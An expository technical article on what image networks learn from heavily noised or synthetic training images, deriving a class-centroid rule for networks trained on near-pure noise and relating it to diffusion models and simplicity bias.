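# What image models learn from noisy and synthetic training images

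## Noise, synthetic images, and what "learning the distribution" means

An image model is a neural network that works with pictures. A classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". A generator produces new pictures, usually from a class name or a text prompt. To train either one, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce its errors on a large collection of examples.

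The quality of those examples often matters a great deal, but networks also learn from surprisingly poor ones. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits after replacing about three quarters of the pixels with random values. A person can hardly make out the digits at that noise level, yet the networks classified roughly 80 to 90% of clean digits correctly. Other researchers train classifiers on synthetic images, which come from a program or a generator rather than a camera or scanner, and then use the classifiers on photographs.

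It is harder to say what such a model has learned from its training images. It may have learned the average look of each class, texture, or some accidental cue, or it may have memorized individual images. Telling these apart takes a little statistics and signal processing.

### Images as draws from a distribution

To a computer, a greyscale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each one is a list (a vector) of 784 numbers. Most such lists look like television static, and only a tiny share look like digits.

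The data distribution is the probability law that says how likely each possible image is. Nobody can write it down for real pictures. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set out the usual assumption: the training images are independent random draws from an unknown distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, and a generator is a second distribution $p_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for the weights. Training tries to bring the second close to the first. A standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

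$$D(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log p_{\text{data}}(x)-\log p_\phi(x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over draws of $x$. The weights have no effect on the first term, so shrinking the gap amounts to raising the average of $\log p_\phi(x)$ over real images.

In practice that average covers only the training images, so a flexible enough model gets the best possible score by putting all its probability on those images and producing nothing else. Such a model has not learned the distribution, which would require giving the right probability to images that are not in the training set but could just as well have been. A model can also learn the distribution partially, getting some of its averages right and most of the others wrong.

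Each example in a labelled dataset is a draw of an image $x$ together with its label $y$. A classifier needs only $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the label given the image. If the digits were printed on patterned wallpaper, and the pattern had nothing to do with the digit, a classifier could ignore the wallpaper without losing accuracy. A generator that works from labels has to model $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of images with a given label, including their wallpaper. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) train a generator and turn it into a classifier with Bayes' rule, choosing the label for which $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$ is largest. They argue that a normal classifier can stop learning once a few convenient features predict the label, while a generator has to account for the whole image. A classifier can't be converted into a generator in the same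 way, because even a perfect $p(y\mid x)$ contains no information about which images are common.

### Two kinds of noise

Input noise is random corruption of the training images that leaves the labels correct. (Some papers call it attribute noise.) Tahmassebpur and colleagues define two versions. In replacement noise, pixel $k$ of a training image becomes

$$\tilde{x}_k=(1-b_k)\,x_k+b_k\,u_k,$$

where $b_k$ equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $u_k$ is a random value, for instance one spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each pixel either survives intact or disappears. At $p=0.75$ about 196 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit survive, and nothing marks which ones. In additive noise every pixel survives faintly:

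$$\tilde{x}_k=(1-p)\,x_k+p\,\xi_k,$$

with $\xi_k$ a random value, usually from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In both versions $p=0$ gives the clean image and $p=1$ gives pure noise.

Many papers add the noise without fading the image first. That works for weak noise, but *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) points out that grey values have a lower and an upper limit, so strong noise added this way has unwanted side effects. Blending is one way to avoid them.

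With either replacement or additive noise, the network receives a faded copy of the image plus random error. Under replacement noise, a pixel's average over the noise is $(1-p)x_k$ plus a constant, which gives the same faded image as additive noise. The remaining error has mean zero and is independent from pixel to pixel.

Whether that static changes during training matters a good deal. Training usually passes over the collection many times, and an experimenter can either corrupt each image once and keep the result or draw fresh noise at every pass. With $p=0.75$ and replacement values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bright pixel of value 0.9 averages 0.60 under the noise, and a black pixel of value 0 averages 0.375. In a single viewing, the random scatter is about 0.3, which is more than the difference between those averages. Over twenty viewings with fresh noise, the scatter of the average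 falls to about 0.07, and the two pixels are easy to tell apart. Fresh noise therefore gives the network many partial views of the same clean picture. With fixed noise, later viewings add no information about the clean picture, so the network can only average across different images.

This distinction has several names. *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies* (2022) calls noise on-line when it changes and off-line when it does not. In *Affinity and Diversity*, Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) use the terms dynamic and static augmentation. They studied more than 200 ways of altering training images on each of two collections, and found that an alteration improved accuracy only if it increased the number of distinct images in training, which a static one cannot do. In *LOBSTgER-enhance* (2026), a project to restore underwater photographs with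 about 2,500 training images, the model quickly memorised patterns and generalised worse when the developers prepared one fixed set of corrupted copies in advance.

Papers are not always clear about whether they used fixed or redrawn noise. The appendix of Tahmassebpur and colleagues lists fixed noise for the main accuracy curves and redrawn noise for a second experiment, which also adds noise at test time. However, the main text describes the clean-test curve as the same in both. Only the fixed-noise curves show how well a network can learn from a single noisy copy of each image.

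### Why noise hides fine detail first

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of light and dark. Slow waves, which cross the picture a few times at most, carry its broad layout. Fast waves carry texture and sharp edges. The number of cycles that fit across the image is the spatial frequency, and fine detail means the content at high frequencies. For a square image with $N$ pixels on each side, the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave it contains:

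$$\hat{x}(u)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i\,u\cdot n/N},\qquad P(u)=|\hat{x}(u)|^2 .$$

Here $n$ indexes pixel positions, $u$ gives the frequency and direction of a wave, and $P(u)$ is the wave's power. Averaging $P$ over all directions gives power as a function of frequency $f$ alone.

For photographs, that curve falls roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ near 2, so a wave ten times finer has about a hundredth of the power. *Image generation with shortest path diffusion* (2023) reports exponents of 2.1 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, and 2.05 for the much larger ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024), a blog post with code, gets 2.45 on a small subset of ImageNet and attributes the higher value to man-made objects with smooth surfaces. White noise, in which each pixel's error is independent of the others, has the same expected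 power at every frequency.

Put the two curves together and the fine detail goes under first. With additive noise of unit variance the faded image has power $(1-p)^2P(f)$ and the noise has power $p^2$, so a frequency stands out from the noise only while

$$P(f)>\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 .$$

If image power falls as $1/f^2$, the highest frequency that still stands out from the noise is proportional to $(1-p)/p$. Compared with its value at $p=0.5$, this frequency is a third as high at $p=0.75$ and a ninth as high at $p=0.9$. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) gives the same relation in terms of length. The length scale at which noise and image have equal power grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise.

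This makes noise behave much like a blur, though the rule holds on average over many images and not necessarily for each one. The change from visible to hidden is gradual. The rule also depends on the falling spectrum of photographs, and *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* finds no such pattern in recorded speech and music.

A more important difference from blurring here is that noise can hide a feature in every single image and still leave traces of it in the distribution. *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin, 2022) shows that the power of the image and the power of the noise add up in expectation. Someone who has enough noisy photographs and knows how strong the noise is could therefore subtract the noise's flat power spectrum and recover the average strength of the fine detail across the collection, but could not restore the fine detail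 of any one photograph.

### Means, covariances and everything else

The average strength of fine detail is one statistic of the collection. The simplest statistics, called low-order, are the mean of each pixel and the covariance of each pair of pixels, which measures whether the two tend to be bright together. Higher-order statistics describe relations among three or more pixels, which neither means nor covariances capture.

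Two classes of images can have the same mean but different covariances, even when each image is only a two-by-two square of pixels. Suppose that in one class either the left or the right column is white, each half the time, and that in the other class either the top or the bottom row is white, each half the time. Every pixel is white half the time in both classes, so the average image of each class is the same flat grey. But the two pixels in the left column always match in the first class (covariance +1/4) and never match in the second (−1/4).

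Now suppose that one class contains, in equal proportions, the eight patterns with an even number of white pixels, and another contains the eight with an odd number. Every pixel is again white half the time, and this time every pair has covariance zero in both classes. Any three pixels also have the same distribution in both classes, so telling the classes apart requires all four.

Real images can contain many more such relations. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel means and 307,720 variances and covariances, but about 80 million distinct triples of pixels. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) separates means and covariances from higher-order relations by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class of CIFAR-10 and drawing artificial images from it. These images have the means and covariances of their class and no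 other structure.

Higher-order statistics and fine detail are different things. The power spectrum averaged over a collection of images depends only on means and covariances, even at high frequencies, so a good deal of information about texture is low-order. Crisp outlines depend on how waves of different frequencies line up, which the power spectrum does not capture.

### How diffusion models generate images

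Most image generators today are diffusion models, which learn to create images by removing noise. *How Much Is a Noisy Image Worth?* (Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis, 2024) describes the method. Training takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a noise level $\sigma_t$ at random, forms $x_t=x_0+\sigma_t z$ with fresh Gaussian noise $z$, and adjusts the network $h_\theta$ to reduce the squared error $\|h_\theta(x_t,t)-x_0\|^2$. The best possible prediction is the average of all clean images that could have led to $x_t$, weighted by how likely each one is given $x_t$. That average is blurry when the noise is heavy and close to the original when it is light. Generation starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level in small steps. A step from $\sigma$ down to $\sigma'$ moves the image a fraction $(\sigma-\sigma')/\sigma$ of the way towards the network's current estimate, so going from 10 to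 9 moves it a tenth of the way. Because noise hides fine detail first, the broad layout emerges in the early steps and the texture in the late ones, as Rissanen and colleagues found.

Ordinary diffusion training draws new noise at each step and uses the clean image as the target. If the training images are already noisy, their own noise stays fixed throughout training. The method of Daras and colleagues adds fresh noise on top of it at each step.

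Synthetic images from a diffusion model can all contain the same error, whereas independent noise varies from image to image and averages out. If a generator draws fur slightly wrong, it may do so in all its pictures of cats, and adding more of them will not correct the mistake.

### Missing, unused and not stored

The claim that a model works "without the image details" could mean that the training images lacked those details, that the model had the details but did not use them, or that it did not store the details of individual images. Each claim needs a different kind of experiment.

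An experimenter can test whether a model does well when detail is missing by degrading the training images and testing on clean ones, as with the noised digits. Good accuracy shows that the task did not require the lost detail, but it doesn't show what the same network would have relied on if the detail had been there.

Testing whether a model uses detail that is present requires the reverse arrangement, in which the model is trained on intact images and the detail is changed at test time to see how the predictions change. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C and MNIST-C, which corrupt the test images of two standard collections, come close to this, but their results are hard to interpret. A drop in accuracy may mean that the classifier relied on the damaged detail, or only that it had never seen damaged images. When Tahmassebpur and colleagues added noise to test digits, networks trained with about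 the same amount of noise were the most accurate, which is evidence that the second effect is real. A model can also learn a feature and hardly use it. Li and colleagues note that their generative classifiers have to model every feature but can give some of them little weight in choosing a label.

To test whether a model has stored individual training images, experimenters have to compare its behaviour or output with those particular images. For generators, they usually search for near-copies. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, measures the distance from each generated image to the closest training image and counts the generated image as memorised if the distance falls below a threshold. A classifier produces only labels and probabilities, so the evidence has to be more indirect, such as unusual confidence on the exact images it trained on.

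Any combination of answers is possible. A classifier may rely heavily on fur texture, a feature cats share, but store no information about any particular cat. A network trained under fixed noise never receives the clean fine detail, but it could still store the noise, since each training image has its own unique pattern.

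## How networks learn classes from almost completely noised images

Tahmassebpur and colleagues ran their noised-digit experiment on multi-layer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. A multi-layer perceptron treats an image as a list of numbers. Every unit in one layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, and nothing in the design indicates which pixels are neighbours. The networks were small, with three hidden layers of 128 units each.

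The experimenters used three collections of 28-by-28 greyscale images: the MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (garments, shoes and bags) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Each has ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. They applied replacement noise to the training images, trained for 20 passes and tested on clean images. They repeated this with 100 separately noised training sets to see how much the results varied by chance.

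When 80% of the pixels in their training images were replaced, the networks still classified about 70% or more of the clean test images correctly on all three collections, and they stayed well above chance beyond 90% replacement. For comparison, *Fashion-MNIST* (2017), which introduced the garment collection, reports that a decision tree trained on clean images classified 79.8% of garments and 87.3% of digits correctly.

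### Matching the noise in training and testing

In an experiment mentioned in the previous section, Tahmassebpur and colleagues noised the test digits as well as the training digits, and networks trained at about the test noise level did best. A network that will classify digits with half their pixels replaced should therefore train on digits with about that much noise, and clean training is best for clean digits.

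However, every trained network in the experiment was more accurate on cleaner test images, and most accurate on clean digits, whatever noise it had trained on. Matching the training noise to the test noise is an option only for someone who knows the test noise and can still choose the training noise. For cases where the test noise is unknown, the experimenters averaged each network's accuracy over all test levels from 0 to 1, and the average was highest at a training noise of about 0.65. This average weights every test level equally, which few real applications would.

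A likely reason for the matching is that a network trained at noise level $p$ learns how probable each label is for images at that level. A network trained on clean digits can rely on the exact values of a few pixels, which replacement noise destroys.

The type of noise matters too, at least for photographs. The classifiers in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) label an image by a vote over many noisy copies of it. On CIFAR-10, at one fixed noise strength, each classifier did best when the copies had the same type of noise as its training images.

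A network can learn to classify noisy images when only some of its training images are noisy. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. When trained only on clean photographs, it correctly classified only about 25% of test photographs in which 20% of the pixels had been turned black or white at random. Adding the same noise to 10 to 20% of the training photographs raised this to about 91% and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by roughly one percentage point.

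### The older theory of small noise

Researchers were adding noise to training inputs by the early 1990s, usually in small amounts and to improve accuracy on ordinary data. In *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy Input Data*, Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) showed that the noise in effect blurs the function the network is trained to learn, replacing its value at each point with an average over the surrounding points. They also noted that the network needs many more presentations of the data to average the noise out.

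Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this does to the training error. Suppose a network with output $y(x)$ receives fresh noise of variance $\eta^2$ on every input at every presentation. Expanding $y$ in powers of the noise and averaging gives

$$\tilde{E}\approx E+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big\langle\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big\rangle ,$$

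where $E$ is the ordinary squared error and the brackets average over the training data. (There is another term with second derivatives, but Bishop shows that at this order it vanishes at the minimum.) The added term penalises a network whose output changes steeply when its input changes a little. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) describes the result as a function that is flat in the neighbourhood of the training points. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) derives a related penalty on large weights for a simplified network, in the limit of very many noise draws.

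Bishop's formula does not apply to the noised digits, because the expansion assumes that the noise is small and is redrawn each time an image is shown. At $p=0.8$ the noise is much larger than the signal, and in the main experiment each image keeps the same noise throughout training.

But for a linear model, the formula is exact at any noise strength, and it hints at what heavy noise does. Let the score for class $i$ be a weighted sum of pixels, $w_i\cdot x$. The penalty is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2|w_i|^2$. As the noise grows, the penalty outweighs everything except the average association between pixels and labels. With $C$ classes of equal size, and targets shifted to average zero, the best weights approach

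$$w_i\approx\frac{1}{\eta^2 C}\,(\bar{x}^{\,i}-\bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the class centroid (the pixel-by-pixel average of the training images in class $i$) and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all training images. A linear model under heavy noise therefore compares each new image with the average image of each class. It is less obvious that a deep, non-linear network should end up doing the same.

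### Deriving the centroid rule

Unlike Bishop, Tahmassebpur and colleagues start with training images that are pure noise and examine what happens when a little of the real picture is added back. Their calculation has four steps.

**Treat the network as kernel regression.** Very wide networks are easier to analyse than narrow ones. As the layers become infinitely wide, each weight moves so little during training that one function, the neural tangent kernel, describes the whole process. The kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ measures how much a small training step on image $x'$ changes the network's output on image $x$. If training minimises squared error and runs to completion, the score for class $i$ on a test image $x_*$ is

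$$f_i(x_*)=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\Theta(x_*,\tilde{x}_\alpha)\,\big[\Theta^{-1}\big]_{\alpha\beta}\,y_{i\beta}.$$

The indices $\alpha$ and $\beta$ run over the $N$ noisy training images, and $y_{i\beta}$ is 1 if image $\beta$ belongs to class $i$ and 0 otherwise. The formula is a weighted vote in which training images that resemble the test image count for more, and the inverse matrix corrects for resemblances among the training images.

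In a fully connected network, the kernel depends on the pixels only through overlaps, including the overlap of each image with itself:

$$q(x,x')=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_k\,x'_k ,$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels. The calculation shifts and scales every clean image so that its pixels have mean 0 and mean square 1, and uses noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The overlap is then about 1 for a picture with itself and about 0 for two unrelated ones.

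**Start from pure noise.** At $p=1$, two different training images have zero overlap on average, and so do a training image and the test image. The kernel matrix of the training images then contains only two distinct values, one on the diagonal and one everywhere else:

$$\Theta=r\,I+s\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{T},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{T}$ is a matrix full of ones. All the training images look equally similar to the test image, so every class gets the same score on average and the network can only guess.

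Let $\epsilon=1-p$ be the fraction of each training image that survives the noise. The test image is clean, so its average overlap with training image $\alpha$ rises from zero to $\epsilon\,q(x_*,x_\alpha)$. Two training images are both noisy, so their overlap rises only by order $\epsilon^2$. At $p=0.97$, these factors are 0.03 and 0.0009. To first order, then, the matrix of similarities between training images stays the same, and only each training image's similarity to the test image changes. Under the kernel, this similarity changes by $t\,\epsilon\,q(x_*,x_\alpha)$, with the same factor $t$ for every training image.

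**Add up the votes by class.** Multiplying the labels by the inverse of $rI+s\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$ subtracts the average label $1/C$ and divides the result by $r$, apart from a constant that is equal for all classes. This leaves

$$f_i(x_*)\approx\text{const}+\frac{t}{r}\,\epsilon\sum_\alpha q(x_*,x_\alpha)\Big(y_{i\alpha}-\frac{1}{C}\Big)
=\text{const}+\frac{t}{r}\,\epsilon\,\frac{N}{C}\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k}x_{*k}\big(\bar{x}^{\,i}_k-\bar{x}_k\big)\right].$$

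Everything outside the square brackets is the same for all classes, so the network picks the class whose centroid, minus the overall average, overlaps most with the test image. These are the centroids of the clean training images, which the network never received.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues call this a nearest-class-mean rule. The name is slightly loose because the score measures overlap rather than distance, so a class with an unusually long centroid can score highest even when another centroid is closer to the test image. The two rules pick the same class if all the centroids have the same length. Subtracting the overall average lowers every class's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order.

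The formula leaves out the random error from accidental overlaps between the test image and the noise. With 784 pixels, the accidental overlap with one training image is typically about $1/\sqrt{784}\approx 0.036$. Suppose a test digit has an average clean overlap of 0.4 with images of its own class and 0.2 with images in general. At $p=0.97$ the difference shrinks to $0.03\times 0.2=0.006$, which is much too small to detect in a single comparison. Averaging over 400 training images cuts the accidental overlap to about 0.0018, which is small enough to detect the difference, so a network can learn from many images that are each of little use alone.

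A network can memorise information about individual training images and still generalise through a simple average of each class. An infinitely wide network that follows the kernel formula fits the label of every noisy training image exactly. When the images are almost pure noise, it can do this only by fitting the unique noise in each one. On a clean test image, what it learned from that noise adds only random error, and the class averages determine the prediction.

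### Why depth, activation and noise type drop out

The centroid rule has the same form for networks of any depth and for a wide range of activation functions (the non-linear function each unit applies to its input). It also holds for many distributions of replacement or additive noise. Tahmassebpur and colleagues attribute this to a symmetry.

At pure noise the training images are exchangeable, because swapping any two of them leaves their statistics unchanged. A kernel matrix that stays the same under every reordering of the images must have one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else. Each layer of the network computes its kernel from the previous layer's, using the same formula for every pair of images, so if the symmetry holds at the input, it holds at every layer. Changing the depth, the activation or the noise changes the numbers $r$ and $s$ but cannot give any training image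 a special role.

The same reasoning applies to $t$. Before any signal arrives, the test image has the same relation to every training image, so each layer must multiply a small change in overlap by the same factor for all of them. Training images are then distinguished only by their overlap with the test image, and the labels group these overlaps by class.

The symmetry doesn't fix the sign of $t$. If $t$ were negative, the network would prefer the class that the test image resembles least. Tahmassebpur and colleagues prove that this can't happen for images and noise scaled as in the derivation, by writing the relevant averages as sums of squares multiplied by powers of a correlation that is never negative. The proof does not extend to all unscaled data, and the 80%-noise experiment used raw pixel values, but the high accuracy in that experiment shows that $t$ was positive.

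The experiments largely support the claim that the choice of activation function makes no difference. The team trained 50 networks for each of four activation functions at every noise level, on 4,000 digits with additive Gaussian noise. The accuracy curves were very similar, though Tanh and Swish did modestly better at the highest noise. Deeper ReLU networks also had average outputs close to the centroid prediction, but their accuracy matched it only broadly.

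*Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) analyses a classifier built from class averages, using artificial data in which each class is a Gaussian cloud around its own centre. If the classes are equal in size and have random centres of equal strength, no other classifier does better in the limit of many dimensions. Heavy noise makes image data more like this case, because the spread of the noise becomes much larger than the differences between images within a class.

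### How much data a given noise level requires

The derivation also gives a rule for trading noise against data. The part of the score that separates the classes grows as $(1-p)\,N/C$. The random part grows more slowly, as $\sqrt{(N/C)/d}$. Dividing one by the other and squaring gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR}\;\propto\;(1-p)^2\,d\,\frac{N}{C}.$$

With 400 images per class and 784 pixels per image, the right-hand side is $0.0009\times784\times400\approx282$ at $p=0.97$ and $0.0001\times784\times400\approx31$ at $p=0.99$. The ratio falls ninefold because the surviving fraction drops from 3% to 1% and is squared. Restoring the ratio takes nine times as many images, or 3,600 per class.

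The ratio is meaningful only in such comparisons, because the law leaves out a constant that depends on the network, the noise and how much the classes differ. A ratio of 282 therefore does not mean that the signal is 282 times as strong as the noise, and the law alone cannot predict accuracy. It can be used to estimate how much more noise a larger training set should tolerate. MNIST has about 6,000 training digits per class, 15 times as many as in the example. With all of them, the surviving fraction could fall by a factor of $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$ at the same ratio, from 3% to about 0.8%.

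The number of pixels matters because the noise in each pixel is independent. Tahmassebpur and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to as much as 64 by 64 before adding noise. Enlarging a digit adds no information about it, but each part of a stroke then covers several pixels, and the network can average over them. At $p=0.97$, accuracy rose with the number of pixels and with the number of training images, which ranged from 1,000 to 4,000.

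They also measured the signal-to-noise ratio directly, from how much the networks' outputs for the correct class varied between 20 differently noised training sets. They then compared its logarithm with that of $N\times d$ to test the predicted proportionality. These experiments kept $p$ fixed, so they test how the ratio depends on data and pixels but not the factor $(1-p)^2$. The evidence for that factor comes from how accuracy falls as noise increases.

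The law holds for moderate amounts of data. Overlaps between training images are tiny, but there are many of them. With 4,000 images at $p=0.97$, their combined effect can reach about $4{,}000\times0.0009=3.6$ on a scale where the noise contributes 1, which is too large to neglect. Tahmassebpur and colleagues argue that these extra terms mostly rescale all the class scores together, without changing which class the network chooses. They acknowledge that the expansion may not converge equally well for every dataset size, which is one reason to fit the overall scale to real networks instead of calculating it.

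Under this law, redrawing the noise on each of 30 passes can help no more than a thirtyfold increase in $N$ would, and it stops helping once the noise in the averages is negligible.

### Do real networks follow the rule?

Real networks have finite width, so the team had to test whether the calculation describes them. The networks for this test differed from those in the experiment at the start of this section in nearly every respect:

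| | 80%-noise experiment | Test of the centroid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | three, 128 units each | two, 2,048 units each |
| Activation | ReLU | erf, a smooth S-shaped curve |
| Training error | cross-entropy | squared error |
| Pixel values | raw, from 0 to 1 | shifted to mean 0 and scaled |
| Training images | a larger set | 4,000 |
| Noise levels | 0 to 1 | mainly 0.9 to 1 |

The centroid formula needed three constants to make numerical predictions: the strength of the centroid score, a baseline, and the size of the random error. The team fitted one set of constants for each collection, without adjusting them for individual images or classes.

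In the most detailed comparison, at $p=0.97$, the researchers made 100 noisy versions of each training set, trained 50 networks on every version, and averaged the outputs of all 5,000 networks for each test image and class. The averages matched the centroid formula almost exactly on digits, garments and Japanese characters. Because the random error averages out, the formula has only two constants to adjust, which is too few to make a wrong formula fit thousands of separate outputs. The match is therefore strong evidence that the average network compares images with class centroids.

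Averaging over thousands of networks hides how individual networks differ, and users normally have only one. The formula's third constant accounts for these differences by adding random error of the size observed between noisy training sets. With this constant, the formula also reproduced the decline in accuracy between $p=0.9$ and $p=1$. Additive Gaussian noise gave similar results.

Below about $p=0.9$, the centroid formula matches the networks less well. With the constants kept at the values fitted at $p=0.97$, the networks did increasingly better than the formula as the noise decreased, down to clean training images. When more of each picture is available, they evidently use more than class averages. The following section covers which statistics come next.

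The accuracy of about 70% at 80% noise lies outside the range where the formula fits well, and it comes from networks with other settings. Class averages probably account for a good part of that accuracy, since they are the strongest signal at high noise and nothing suggests that they stop being useful at 80%. But the experiments do not show that the networks used only class averages, and the widening gap below $p=0.9$ suggests that they didn't.

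### Objects that move about the frame

The accuracy of a network that follows the centroid rule depends on how informative the class averages are. Tahmassebpur and colleagues say that their result does not make such networks robust to noise on every dataset. Their datasets are about as favourable as image data gets. The average of many centred zeros is a blurred ring, the average of many ones is a blurred bar, and trousers and pullovers occupy different parts of the frame. The rule would fail completely on the two-by-two patterns from the previous section, where white columns and white rows have the same flat grey average.

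If the objects in a class shift a little from picture to picture, the class average is blurred. If the blur halves the differences between class averages, the network needs four times as many images, just as it would if the surviving signal were halved. If an object is equally likely to appear anywhere, and wraps round at the edges, every pixel has the same average, and the centroid rule can use only overall brightness or colour. Real photographs are less extreme, since photographers tend to put their subject near the middle. The average photograph of a ship might also be bluish because of the sea, which would help a classifier even though the colour contains no information about the shape of ships.

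A network could still learn from the relations between pixels, but these fade much faster under noise. A pixel's mean keeps a fraction $1-p$ of its signal, a product of two pixels keeps $(1-p)^2$, and a product of three keeps $(1-p)^3$.

Mathematicians have studied a simpler version of the problem, called multireference alignment, partly because it arises when microscopes image molecules in unknown positions. An observer receives many noisy copies of one signal, each shifted by an unknown amount around a circle, and has to reconstruct the signal. *Multireference Alignment is Easier with an Aperiodic Translation Distribution* (Abbe, Bendory and colleagues, 2017) studies how many copies this takes when the noise is strong. If all shifts are equally likely, the number grows at least as fast as $1/\text{SNR}^3$, where SNR is the signal's energy divided by the noise variance. If the shifts follow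 an uneven, non-repeating distribution, the exponent falls to 2. *The sample complexity of multi-reference alignment* (2017) gives a method that achieves the cubic rate for typical signals by averaging products of three values. Without shifts, the number of copies needed grows only as $1/\text{SNR}$, as in the centroid law.

Raising $p$ from 0.97 to 0.99 lowers this ratio about ninefold. The observer would then need roughly nine times as many images if the object stays put, more than 80 times as many if its position varies unevenly, and more than 700 times as many if it can be anywhere. These figures illustrate how quickly movement can increase the number of images needed, but they should not be read as forecasts for a classifier, because reconstructing a signal is harder than choosing between ten classes.

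Movement may also be almost harmless at lower noise. *Multi-Reference Alignment in High Dimensions* (Romanov, Bendory and Ordentlich, 2020) shows that unknown shifts barely increase the number of copies needed when the noise variance is below about $L/(2\log L)$, where $L$ is the length of the signal. Above this threshold, the number rises steeply. For 784 pixels of unit variance, the threshold is a noise variance of about 59, or $p\approx0.88$ in the additive model. The theorem concerns very long signals, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that $p=0.8$ and $p=0.97$ could be quite different problems for images with moving objects.

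At extreme noise, a multi-layer perceptron could well do better than a convolutional network, even though convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over the image and so are the obvious choice for objects that move. Tahmassebpur and colleagues expect their symmetry argument to cover any architecture whose infinitely wide version has a kernel with the same exchangeability at pure noise, but the resulting rule might be worse for a convolutional network. If the network averaged its features over all positions, shifting a training image would not change the kernel. The first-order response is a weighted sum of the training image's pixels, and the only such sum that never changes under shifts weights all positions equally. The network could therefore use only average brightness and colour, even on perfectly centred digits. Practical convolutional networks keep some sensitivity to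 position, so the effect would be weaker.

Published tests on photographs do not settle the question, because their noise is too weak or their training sets include clean images. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues replaced at most 20% of an image's pixels in their main experiments, and 40% in preliminary runs. When 20% of the pixels in every training image were replaced, ResNet-18 still classified about 91% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Their Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about twice the typical spread of a photograph's pixels. At $p=0.97$, by comparison, the noise is 32 times as large as the signal. *Noise-robust neural networks and methods thereof* describes training on extremely noisy photographs together with noiseless ones, but a network can learn the classes from the noiseless ones.

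One result suggests that convolutional networks behave differently, though it comes from moderate noise. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, the type of noise at a fixed strength made no difference to a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, but it did affect two convolutional networks. A direct test would train both kinds of network on photographs with more than 90% of the pixels replaced and no clean images, once with the objects centred and once with them shifted at random. If the centroid account carries over, accuracy should fall sharply in the shifted version, and a simple classifier built from class averages should do about as well as the networks in both versions.

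## Which image statistics networks learn first

At lower noise, the networks in the previous section used more than class averages. Experiments on clean images suggest which statistics come next, because researchers can stop training partway through and examine what a network has learned.

Refinetti and colleagues conjecture that a network classifies by low-order statistics early in training and takes higher-order ones into account later. They call this the distributional simplicity bias. In images, the network would use class means first, then covariances, then relations among three or more pixels. Under heavy noise, only the means remain usable. The conjecture applies to networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of examples.

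### The order in a single neuron

For a single neuron, a short calculation gives the order. Suppose that two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common, and that the inputs $x$ average to zero overall. The neuron's output is $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ holds the weights and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function. If training minimises squared error, the average step is

$$\Delta w\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\sigma(w\cdot x))\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x\big].$$

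Refinetti and colleagues expand this in powers of $w$. The term without $w$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[y\,x]=m/2$, where $m=\mu_+-\mu_-$ is the difference between the class means, so the weights first grow in the direction of $m$. At this stage the neuron follows a two-class version of the centroid rule.

The next term contains the covariance matrix of the inputs. When the two terms balance, the weights satisfy

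$$w\;\propto\;S^{-1}m,$$

where $S$ is the average covariance within a class. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier that gives less weight to pixels that vary a lot within each class. Suppose two uncorrelated pixels both differ by 1 between the class means, but the first has variance 4 within each class and the second has variance 1. The mean difference weights them equally, which puts the two classes $2/\sqrt5\approx0.89$ standard deviations apart. Fisher's rule gives the second pixel four times the weight of the first and moves the classes 1.12 standard deviations apart.

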